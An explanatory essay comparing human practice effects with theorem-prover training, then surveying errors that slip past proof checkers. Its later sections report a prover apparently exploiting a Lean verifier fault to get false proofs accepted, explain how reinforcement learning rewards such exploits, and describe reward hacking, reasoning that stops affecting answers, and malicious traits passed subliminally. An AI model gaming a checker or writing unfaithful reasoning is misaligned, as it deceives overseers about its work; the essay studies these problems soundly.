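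In 1977, Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider showed that the kind of practice matters as well as the amount. Their volunteers memorized a few characters and then looked for them in brief displays. When the same characters were always the targets, the search became fast, and the number of characters to look for hardly mattered. When a character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next, practice helped very little. Shiffrin and Schneider called the effortless search automatic processing and the effortful search controlled processing.

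They also tested what happens when a habit becomes wrong. Volunteers practiced for about 2,100 trials with one set of consonants as targets and another as distractors, and then the two sets swapped roles. Performance fell below its level before any practice, and the volunteers needed nearly 1,000 more trials to get back to it.

In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), John Anderson proposed a mechanism he called knowledge compilation. A learner starts with facts and general if–then rules for using them. Solving 2x + 3 = 7, for example, takes one rule to subtract the 3 and another to divide by 2. With practice, the learner merges the two rules into one that goes straight from ax + b = c to x = (c − b)/a. Practice also builds facts into the rules, so someone who often dials a phone number no longer has to recall the number first.

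If Anderson is right, practice on some equations should help with new equations of the same form. A theory that Gordon Logan published six years later predicts very little benefit of this kind.

### A race between memory and counting

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) proposes that people store a separate memory each time they solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, these memories race against each other and against the slow method, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. In this theory, people get faster with practice only because more memories enter the race, not because the slow method or the retrieval of any single memory speeds up.

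Suppose retrieving a memory takes between 400 and 1,400 milliseconds, with every time in that range equally likely. The fastest of N memories then takes 400 + 1,000/(N + 1) milliseconds on average. That is 900 milliseconds for one memory, 650 for three, 500 for nine and 410 for ninety-nine, so early practice helps far more than later practice.

Psychologists have found diminishing returns like these in tasks from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems. The usual formula is the power law of practice,

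RT = a + b·N^(−c),

where RT is the time needed on the Nth attempt, a is the shortest time that practice can achieve, b is how much there is to gain and c sets the rate of learning.

Logan tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge equations such as A + 2 = C. At first, they count forward from A to check. The volunteers practiced 80 equations, each 72 times, over 12 sessions. They used ten letters from one half of the alphabet and added 2, 3, 4 or 5. For true equations that added 2, Logan's best-fitting curve was 384 + 2,052·N^(−0.317) milliseconds, which gives these times:

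| Attempt at the same equation | Time on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1st | 2,436 ms |
| 2nd | 2,031 ms |
| 10th | 1,373 ms |
| 36th | 1,043 ms |
| 72nd | 913 ms |

The second attempt is about 400 milliseconds faster than the first, but the 72nd is only about 2 milliseconds faster than the 71st.

People could have sped up just by counting faster, so the speed-up alone doesn't show that they switched to memory. Logan's main evidence was how much longer people took when they had more letters to count. In the first session, each extra letter added 486 milliseconds. In the twelfth, it added only 45, which seemed too fast for counting. In a thirteenth session, the volunteers applied the same rule to the other half of the alphabet and lost most of the benefit of practice, with each extra letter adding about 400 milliseconds.

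Other experiments also suggest that people remember particular problems. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) cite an alphabet study in which people who had practiced only a few problems could also answer them quickly in reverse, as they would if they were recalling a link between letters. *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy for the Association Among Reading, Spelling, and Math Learning Skill* reports that 137 children slowed down a lot when they switched to new items but were still slightly faster than when they began, so they had learned something general too.

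In Logan's theory, then, practice works like a lookup list with counting as the backup.

### Do people really stop counting?

One group of problems, the equations that added 5, didn't fit Logan's curves. They suddenly became easier after about 24 attempts, and several volunteers said they had deliberately memorized them because they were the hardest. When Logan tried the task himself, he remembered A + 5 = F as the initials of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. Separate curves for the attempts before and after the change fitted much better than a single curve.

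In 2020, Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues pointed out in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval Models* that quick answers to these problems had flattened the average. For equations adding 2, 3 or 4, each extra letter still added about 125 milliseconds to the answer time after 12 sessions. Reciting a letter of the alphabet, aloud or silently, takes about that long, so the volunteers may have been counting fast.

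Thevenot and colleagues then trained 19 people for 25 sessions, about twice as long as in the original experiment. Even at the end of training, people took longer when they had more letters to count, if the problems with the largest number are excluded. Only six of the 19 showed the sudden improvement on the excluded problems.

The original task also allowed a shortcut. If someone practices with the letters A to J and adds at most 5, the letter P appears only in false equations. They can then reject J + 5 = P from the P alone, without doing any arithmetic, much as a network can exploit an accidental pattern in its training data. Such cases explained part of the sudden improvement, but a sudden improvement remained when Thevenot and colleagues removed them.

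Asking people to produce the answer removes that shortcut. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021), in *Do production and verification tasks in arithmetic rely on the same cognitive mechanisms?*, trained 17 people this way. Average times fell from 2.7 to 1.5 seconds over 12 sessions. Larger additions still took longer, except for the largest, which many people had memorized, so most of the improvement could have come from faster counting.

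Faster counting can explain why people slowed down on new letters if practice speeds up the step from one particular letter to the next. Someone who has practiced going from C to D hasn't practiced going from M to N. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) includes both this effect and memory. In one of the experiments it reproduces, people who trained on A, C, E and so on relied more on memory than people who trained on A, B, C and so on. The model suggests that counting and recall coexist even after long practice.

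Recall does take over completely in some tasks. *Bending the Power Law* (Rickard, 1997) used an invented operation in which 4 # 17 means 17 − 4 = 13, then 13 + 1 = 14, then 14 + 17 = 31. By about the 60th time they saw a problem, people had switched entirely to memory, possibly because this procedure has no familiar sequence to run through quickly.

Rickard disagreed with Logan about how people switch from calculation to recall. His results fitted one power law for calculation and another for recall, but no single power law fitted the whole course of practice. Rickard concluded that people choose one method at the start and can't run both to the end. This matters for the comparison with machines because the slow method always runs as a backup in Logan's race, while in Rickard's account a person has to decide to use it.

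Averages can hide switches like these. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 learning curves from four online mental exercises, each with 500 scores. The average curves were smooth, but individual curves were better described as several power laws joined together, often with a brief drop in performance at the join. This is probably because people improve gradually with one strategy, then switch to a better one they haven't practiced yet. Even within one strategy, the power law may not be the right formula. *Refining the Law of Practice* found that a delayed exponential fitted better in most tasks. With an exponential, each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, whereas with a power law that fraction shrinks.

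### Turning one proof into a rule

Programs have also compiled reasoning into faster forms without training a network. In *Explanation-Based Generalization* (1986), Tom Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli described a method that learns from a single example by proving why it is an example. One of their illustrations was a cup. The program starts with a small theory:

- Anything liftable, stable and open at the top is a cup.
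- Anything light with a handle is liftable.
- Anything with a flat bottom is stable.
- Anything with a hollow that points upwards is open at the top.

Now give it one object, a light red mug that belongs to Anna and has a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow that points upwards. The program proves in four steps that the mug is a cup. It then goes back through the proof to see which facts it used. The color and the owner played no part, so it drops them. It also replaces this particular mug with a variable x, because the proof would work for any object with the same features. The result is a new rule:

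light(x) ∧ handle(x) ∧ flat-bottom(x) ∧ upward-hollow(x) → cup(x).

The next time the program is given such an object, it can apply this rule instead of repeating the proof. AlphaGeometry similarly traces its training proofs backwards to discard points that a theorem doesn't need.

The rule is exactly as sound as the theory, so the program gains only speed. Both count a small bucket with a handle as a cup, because the theory is too crude to distinguish buckets from cups, and both miss a Chinese teacup without a handle. A network trained on photographs of cups might recognize the teacup, but if most of the cups in its training data were red, it might also treat redness as evidence that an object is a cup. The theory prevents that mistake in the learned rule, but somebody has to write the theory first.

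Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, used a similar method to learn while it solved problems. When Soar's rules didn't determine the next step, it created a subgoal and searched for an answer. Then it traced which of the original facts the answer depended on, and stored a rule called a chunk that gave the same answer whenever those facts held again. If the trace left out something the answer depended on, the chunk could apply where its answer was wrong.

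Newell and Rosenbloom originally proposed chunking to explain the power law in people. Small patterns come up often, so a learner who has stored a few of them saves time on almost every problem. Large patterns come up rarely, so learning them takes longer and helps less. Chunking therefore predicts diminishing returns, as Logan's theory does, but it predicts more benefit on new problems than Logan's theory because new problems contain patterns the learner has already stored.

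### When learned rules slow a program down

A program that stores every rule it can learn may end up slower than when it started. Steven Minton studied this utility problem in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a planning program from Carnegie Mellon University. Before a learned rule can save any time, the program has to check whether it applies. Minton measured a rule's value as

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of checking.

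Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, but applies to only one decision in a hundred and takes 5 milliseconds to check every time. Its utility is 200 × 0.01 − 5, or −3 milliseconds per decision. A thousand such rules would add three seconds to every decision, even though each is correct and sometimes useful. PRODIGY therefore estimated the utility of its rules and discarded those that took more time to check than they saved.

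A neural network mostly avoids this problem because a pass through it takes the same time whether it was trained on a thousand examples or a million. But each pass still takes computing time, as it did with Suda's guide for Vampire.

In Logan's account of human memory, each additional memory of a problem makes the answer faster, the opposite of what happens in PRODIGY, because all the memories race at once to supply the answer. In Logan's simulations, the slow method won only 21% of races by the 16th time a problem appeared and 16% by the 32nd.

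### Habits that hide a better answer

A method that comes to mind quickly can stop a person from looking for a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the large jar, then pour out 21 once and 3 twice. After several puzzles that the same method solves, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is shorter. Most people used the old method, while people who hadn't done the earlier puzzles nearly always found the shorter one.

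Another puzzle had jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a goal of 25. The long method gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives 25. Many people who had practiced the long method failed to solve this puzzle. They had been doing these puzzles for only a few minutes, so it doesn't take years of practice to form a habit this strong.

Experts can also miss a better solution when they already know a familiar one. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players positions with two ways to win, a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Many players found the familiar checkmate and missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar checkmate. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, players of the same strength found the shorter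 one.

The familiar solution reduced the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. But the effect was smaller for better players, so greater skill doesn't always mean less flexibility. A chess master has probably seen enough exceptions to know when a familiar pattern can mislead. Mixing two kinds of logic problem helped BERT in a similar way.

### Skill without an explanation

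Experts often can't report how they did something. In a 2001 study, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked experienced golfers and novices about putting. The experts described how to putt in general more fully than the novices did, but remembered less about the putt they had just made. They remembered more when they had to use an oddly shaped putter, presumably because they had to pay attention to each step again.

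A network that answers without writing its steps also leaves no record of what it did. Unlike the network, though, the golfers still had the general knowledge, and an unfamiliar tool made them use it.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make good decisions, agreed on two conditions for trusting intuitions that experts can't explain. The environment must be regular enough for visible cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters can meet both conditions, but stock pickers probably can't meet the first, however long they practice. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel as sure of a bad intuition as of a good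 one.

Formal proof meets both conditions unusually well, since the rules never change and Lean accepts or rejects a proof within seconds. But correct feedback isn't enough if the practice problems have regularities that other problems lack, as when BERT learned to count rules.

### How far the comparison holds

Practice and training both do work in advance so that answering takes less time later, but what they store can be quite different. Logan's volunteers mainly became faster at 80 particular equations. That kind of learning would be of little use to a theorem prover, because most of its goals are new. The closest machine equivalent to what Logan's theory describes is probably the catalogue of symbol patterns that the winning contest model memorized. Anderson's merged rules are closer to what most researchers want from a network, because they also apply to new cases.

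People and networks both lose some flexibility, but with different effects. Logan's volunteers slowed down on the unfamiliar half of the alphabet and went back to a method that still worked. The internalized counters of Tsilivis and colleagues were as fast as ever on unusual inputs but often gave wrong answers.

The amounts of practice are hard to compare. Each volunteer in the alphabet experiment judged 5,760 equations, while the first Hex network that Anthony and colleagues trained learned from about a billion simulated games. But the volunteers already knew the alphabet and how to count. The network began with random weights and learned to play in positions it had never seen. Explanation-based learning needs only one example because its theory already contains everything in the new rule. Much of the apparent gap in data therefore comes from differences in what the learners know at the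 start.

People also don't have a separate teacher and student. Tsilivis and colleagues require the slow and fast networks to belong to the same family partly because human learning changes a single brain. Expert iteration comes fairly close to this, and Anthony and colleagues compare it to a player who studies positions to improve their intuition, then uses that intuition to guide further analysis. A network that learns chess from Stockfish is a much weaker match because it never does the search itself. Even in expert iteration, though, search and training are separate programs that alternate, whereas a person learns while solving the problem.

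People and networks differ most when no quick answer is available. In Logan's theory, a person who can't remember an answer keeps counting until they reach it. A network always produces an output, whether or not it has seen anything like the question, so its designers have to provide the slow method and decide when to use it. People don't always switch when they should, either. Luchins's volunteers had a method that worked, so nothing prompted them to look for a shorter one, and the chess players found the better checkmate only when the familiar one was no longer possible. Clear failure most reliably makes people think again. When a network guides a proof search, an error message from Lean can have the same effect, but a network that answers alone gets no such signal.

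## What errors can pass a proof checker and reach the trained model?

A proof checker can accept a valid proof of a statement other than the intended one, or a fault in the checker can let an invalid proof through. If a program checks only the final answer, the reasoning before it can be wrong or irrelevant. Even correct examples can pass unwanted traits from the model that wrote them to the trained model, and keeping only successful attempts gives too much weight to easy problems and familiar methods. Proving the wrong statement mostly undermines the claimed result, while a checker fault can undermine both the result and the training. The other errors mainly affect what the trained model learns.

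### Proofs of the wrong statement

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the Xena blog, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This line of Lean looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved, even though it compiles.

That mistake wastes a prover's time but doesn't mislead anyone. A mistake that leaves the statement true but easier is worse, because Lean then accepts a proof and people may think the original problem is solved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) cites Erdős problem 124 as an example. Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the error in the formal statement until the prover found a trivial proof.

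Sometimes the Lean code doesn't attempt the main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of these (13%) doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

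Checking a statement can take a lot of work. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the theorem false. But the proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem weaker.

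Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such mistakes in five collections of problems used to test provers. They ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, including those from different versions of the same collection, and found 398 faults that Lean could confirm. Half of these were in ProverBench, where the files declared statements as axioms, so a prover could "prove" a statement by citing the axiom. Other problems had hypotheses that contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed.

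Faulty problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had been impossible to prove as written. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7B version then solved three of them and another prover solved two, though neither had solved any before. The researchers also tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, and scores fell because some of the original statements had been too easy.

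These mistakes, such as AlphaProof's mistranslated exercises, do less damage to training. Flawed axioms and contradictory hypotheses are exceptions because they reward a prover for finding the flaw instead of doing the mathematics.

Automatic checks work well for mechanical mistakes, such as a subtraction that Lean cuts off at zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend turning off a Lean feature that treats an undeclared name as a new variable, since it can hide a typing error in a statement. But a program that looks for suspicious patterns can't determine what the author meant, so the researchers used language models to compare 92 formal statements with the original problems. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It can therefore help choose which statements to check, but an expert still has to read them.

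*Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a similar limit in a test on proofs about games. An audit flagged all six statements that were true only because their conditions could never hold. Neither the audit nor Lean caught theorems about the wrong goal, or mistakes in the rules of the modeled game.

### A prover that exploited a fault

A fault in the checker is more dangerous for training because the same trick may work on many problems. Suppose a prover makes 32 attempts at a hard theorem, each earning 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. If one attempt passes by exploiting a fault and the 31 legitimate attempts fail, the average reward is 0.03. Under the group comparison from the section on search, the exploit scores +0.97 and becomes more likely, while each legitimate attempt scores −0.03. Training therefore reinforces the trick most on problems that the prover can't solve legitimately.

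In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe training with this kind of reward and 32 attempts per theorem. They tested the finished models with Lean 4.9.0, which had a fault in the software around the kernel that could cause a proof with a gap to be reported as complete. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs that relied on this fault. One was for a miniF2F problem, and the other two were PutnamBench proofs by the smaller model, which has 7 billion weights.

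In their April 2025 report, Ren and colleagues had presented the smaller model's PutnamBench results as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. It had solved 13 problems that the version with 671 billion weights hadn't, and it often used an unusual technique for counting finite sets. There was something else odd about its results:

| Problems solved on PutnamBench, 1,024 attempts each | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
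|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 23 | 11 |
| 671B model | 16 | 49 |

Reasoning tripled the large model's score but halved the small model's. The small model also produced false proofs on this benchmark, so some of its apparent skill may have come from the fault.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) credits DeepSeek's researchers with reporting the exploit. Vamshi and Yang examined every PutnamBench proof that Lean accepted from the 7B model in their own experiments. When the model wrote whole proofs, they discarded 4 false ones with 32 attempts per problem and 8 with 128. With a tree search, they discarded 11 and 19, respectively. These numbers are large compared with the model's originally reported scores, which were between 9 and 15 problems with the same numbers of attempts.

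Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the higher counts to their tree search. But the search gave a branch more credit whenever Lean accepted one of its proofs, so a false proof would have drawn more attempts to the same branch.

These tests used finished models, so they can't show exactly when the model learned the trick. Reinforcement learning is a likely source, because a false proof would have earned the full reward if training used a version of Lean with the same fault. DeepSeek could also have included false proofs among the successful attempts it trained the model to imitate.

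Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, which exposes this kind of cheating. An unfinished proof depends on a placeholder axiom, even when its text doesn't contain the word that normally marks a gap. Vamshi and Yang checked the axioms and found the false proofs, which a search for the word had missed.

The same list exposed a fault that Trail of Bits, a security company, describes in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or by running compiled code, and the two methods gave different results for an extreme input. Trail of Bits used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was working correctly, but the proof depended on an extra axiom, visible in the list, that lets the kernel accept the compiled code's results.

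### When the kernel is wrong

Checking the axioms doesn't help if a bug makes the kernel itself accept a false proof. Several such bugs became known in the summer of 2026. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on July 22.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, a famous open problem, says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel skipped a check on part of an unusual data-type definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers had a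 fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could also let false proofs past Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

The false disproof also got past nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but a version from a week earlier had a different one, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Lean's postmortem explains this in passages that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

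More fixes followed in August. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of these bugs affected people who used Comparator without a second checker. Eleven days later, *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) fixed others. An OpenAI researcher had found one of them using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it.

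It isn't clear that any prover has learned to exploit the kernel during training. The Collatz bug required a program that passed a malformed definition straight to the kernel, which an ordinary proof doesn't do. But people looking for weaknesses found several of these bugs with help from language models, so a prover rewarded for accepted proofs might find one too. In October 2025, Jason Rute raised a similar worry that long proofs from AI trained by reinforcement learning might contain subtle hacks, and said these proofs concerned him more than other AI-assisted proofs (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

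The main remedy is to check each proof with more than one kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024) argued for this before the recent bugs. Soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer didn't foresee an error, so ordinary tests often miss them. A different developer may not make the same mistake. Comparator can run nanoda as well as Lean's own kernel. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, its guarantee then requires only one of the two kernels to be correct. Comparator also confirms that the finished proof is for the statement the user supplied, so a prover can't substitute an easier one.

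How much a second kernel helps depends on how it was written. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, shared the Collatz bug because its developers copied the relevant part of the official design. Nanoda rejected both of the OpenAI agent's exploits but accepted a false proof based on another of the August bugs, which Lean's developers believe lean4lean doesn't have. Two kernels are safer than one, but a single proof can exploit a mistake they share or a separate mistake in each.

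The Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In November 2026, the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all the invalid proofs, while several other checkers accepted at least one. A perfect score suggests that a checker catches the kinds of error in the test set, but the checker could still miss a kind that nobody has thought of.

### Right answers with irrelevant reasoning

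Lean checks every step of a complete proof. In much language model training, however, a program checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning can get through, as it did with STaR. With reinforcement learning, a model may also get better at a task while its written reasoning stops affecting its answers.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this on 40 kinds of puzzle. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, by rewarding only its answers, and measured its reasoning in two ways before and after training.

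The first measure is whether the reasoning affects the answer. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens and made the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability that it then gives its original answer, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. The score is

CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS measures how different the two probabilities are and is zero if they are equal. If the model is 90% sure of its answer before it has written anything and stays 90% sure throughout, the score is zero.

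The second measure is whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to use. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the reasoning with the answer removed and tries to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. This test is generous because reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

After training, the reasoning had less effect on the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks and was less sufficient in 17. The score for its effect on the answer ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On one task, rearranging matrices, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

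They then trained the same model to answer the puzzles directly. On tasks where both scores had been low, the direct-answer model was about 5 points more accurate than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate. So on the first group of tasks, the model trained to reason had probably learned to get the answer without using the reasoning it wrote.

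The goal of internalization is a model that no longer needs its written steps, but this model still writes them. A reader may think the steps explain the answer, and another model trained on them will learn to produce text that contributed little to solving the problem.

One of the two remedies Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tried was to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks with very low scores and collected explanations without final answers from o3-mini, a stronger model.

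| Examples shown first | Effect on the answer (CIR) | Sufficient reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | under 10% |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 65% |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 75% |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The other remedy added one of the two measures to the reward and used no examples from a stronger model. It improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. It didn't reliably raise accuracy on tasks the model could hardly do at all. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, but scores also rose on a stricter version of the measure that removes such repetition.

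Lean provers have a related problem when they write a plan before the proof, because the kernel doesn't check the plan. Ren and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs often didn't follow the plans it had written, so early in training they penalized proofs that left out planned lemmas. They report that this made the model more accurate, especially on theorems that needed several steps.

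### Traits that survive filtering

Even when every example is correct, a student model can pick up unrelated traits from its teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that were plain lists of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favorite animal, the original model chose the owl 12% of the time, and the trained copy more than 60%.

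The same thing happened with harmful traits. One teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Its students gave malicious answers after training on its lists of numbers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. In another experiment, the teacher wrote solutions to math word problems. The researchers discarded solutions with wrong answers or signs of malice, but the students still picked up the trait. A filter for correct answers therefore doesn't reliably remove it.

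The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start with weights θ, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. On an input x, its output changes by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the output depends on each weight. If the student trains to match that output by reducing the squared error, its weights move in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

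Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even if x has nothing to do with owls. Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a similar result for a single small training step, but their proof doesn't establish how strong the effect will be over a full training run.

Later experiments suggest the effect is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have produced different outputs. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts often suppressed it.

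*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the unwanted trait was easier to see. The researchers used a prompt that encouraged a model to cheat on coding problems by writing code to satisfy a faulty test. They discarded every solution that cheated and trained the model on the honest ones, with the encouragement removed from the prompt. The trained model cheated more than before. The researchers think this is because an unusual amount of the reasoning behind the honest solutions was still about cheating. As with the math solutions, checking the outcomes didn't remove the influence of the prompt or model that had produced them.

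The same group later reversed the method. They generated answers with a prompt that discouraged cheating, then trained on those answers paired with a prompt that allowed cheating. This reduced several kinds of bad behavior, including writing code to satisfy faulty tests.

Theorem provers often meet the condition for passing on hidden traits, which is that teacher and student share a base model. In Goedel-Prover's later rounds, for instance, each new prover started from the same base model as the one whose proofs it learned from. No one yet knows whether formal proofs carry traits as lists of numbers do. Even if they do, the results of a prover that only writes proofs are safe, because Lean checks each one. The risk is greater for a general language model that trains on its own proofs and also gives answers that nobody checks. Using a teacher from a different base model would probably help,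 but then the model could no longer learn from its own proofs.

### What happens when only successes are kept

Most provers learn only from successful proofs, so their training data overrepresents easy problems and familiar methods compared with the original problem set. This can make a prover worse at hard problems even if every proof is correct, as a small example shows.

Suppose there are 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and the prover makes 16 attempts at each. It uses a familiar method in 90% of attempts and an unusual one in 10%. On easy problems, the familiar method works 60% of the time and the unusual one 30%. On hard problems, the familiar method never works and the unusual one works 5% of the time. After each round, the prover trains on all its successful proofs and then uses each method in proportion to its share of those proofs.

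| Round | Attempts with the unusual method | Easy proofs, familiar method | Easy proofs, unusual method | Hard proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 864 | 48 | 8 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 902 | 29 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 925 | 17 | 3 |

The prover is gradually losing the only method that works on half the problems, but it seems to be improving because the total number of proofs rises each round.

Keeping just one random proof per problem, as Goedel-Prover does, changes the result. After the first round, the data contains 100 easy proofs, about 5 of which use the unusual method, and about 8 hard proofs, all of which use it. The method's share rises from 10% to 12%, so the prover will use it more often in the next round.

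The example exaggerates the problem by assuming that the prover can't learn which method suits which problem. A real network can partly learn this, but it has few examples to learn from on hard problems it rarely solves. One remedy is to give extra reward for unusual correct solutions. A bonus of this kind helped Maniparambil and colleagues' model solve more of the very hard math problems.

Ren and colleagues dealt with the shortage of hard examples in two ways. In each round, they concentrated on problems that earlier provers hadn't solved. They also had DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, break hard theorems into smaller statements, which a 7B prover tried to prove separately. When it proved all of them, they had a complete proof of a theorem that it couldn't prove in one go. This produced hundreds of examples for training the final model.

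With this approach, the two models together solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems, almost as many as the finished 671B prover. The researchers also used these problems for training, so the result doesn't measure performance on new ones. The method also depends on the general model dividing the theorem usefully. If any part remains unproved, there is no complete proof to learn from, although the parts the prover solved can serve as easier exercises.

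## What can be trusted when the fast model answers alone?

When a fast model answers alone, people can trust an estimate of how often it is right on similar questions, but they have no guarantee for any single answer. A proof's guarantee doesn't extend to a network trained on it. Training lowers an average loss, so the network may still get some of its training examples wrong. The examples also don't determine how it will answer a new question, because many networks fit them equally well but answer new questions differently.

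Guaranteeing a network's answers requires a proof about the network itself. Tsilivis and colleagues gave one, but only for a single task, parity, and a simplified network. Without such a proof, trust depends on how people use the output. The table compares the options for a network that is right 90% of the time and uses 1 unit of computing per question. A check also uses 1 unit, and the slow procedure uses 1,000. The figures assume that the check and the slow procedure never make mistakes.

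| Arrangement | Average cost | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow procedure alone | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Network proposes, checker decides | 2 | 0% | 10% |
| Network first, slow procedure if the check fails | 102 | 0% | 0% |
| Network alone | 1 | 10% | 0% |

### The network proposes and the checker decides

If the checker is exact, every accepted answer is as reliable as the checker, however bad the network is. An extreme example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20, 2026. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that he had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a printed proof would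 be far too long for any human to check, so Alpöge instead published about 17 million lines of Lean code.

Checking the proof took much less time than finding it. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news item, reports that the independent checker nanoda took about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took about three.

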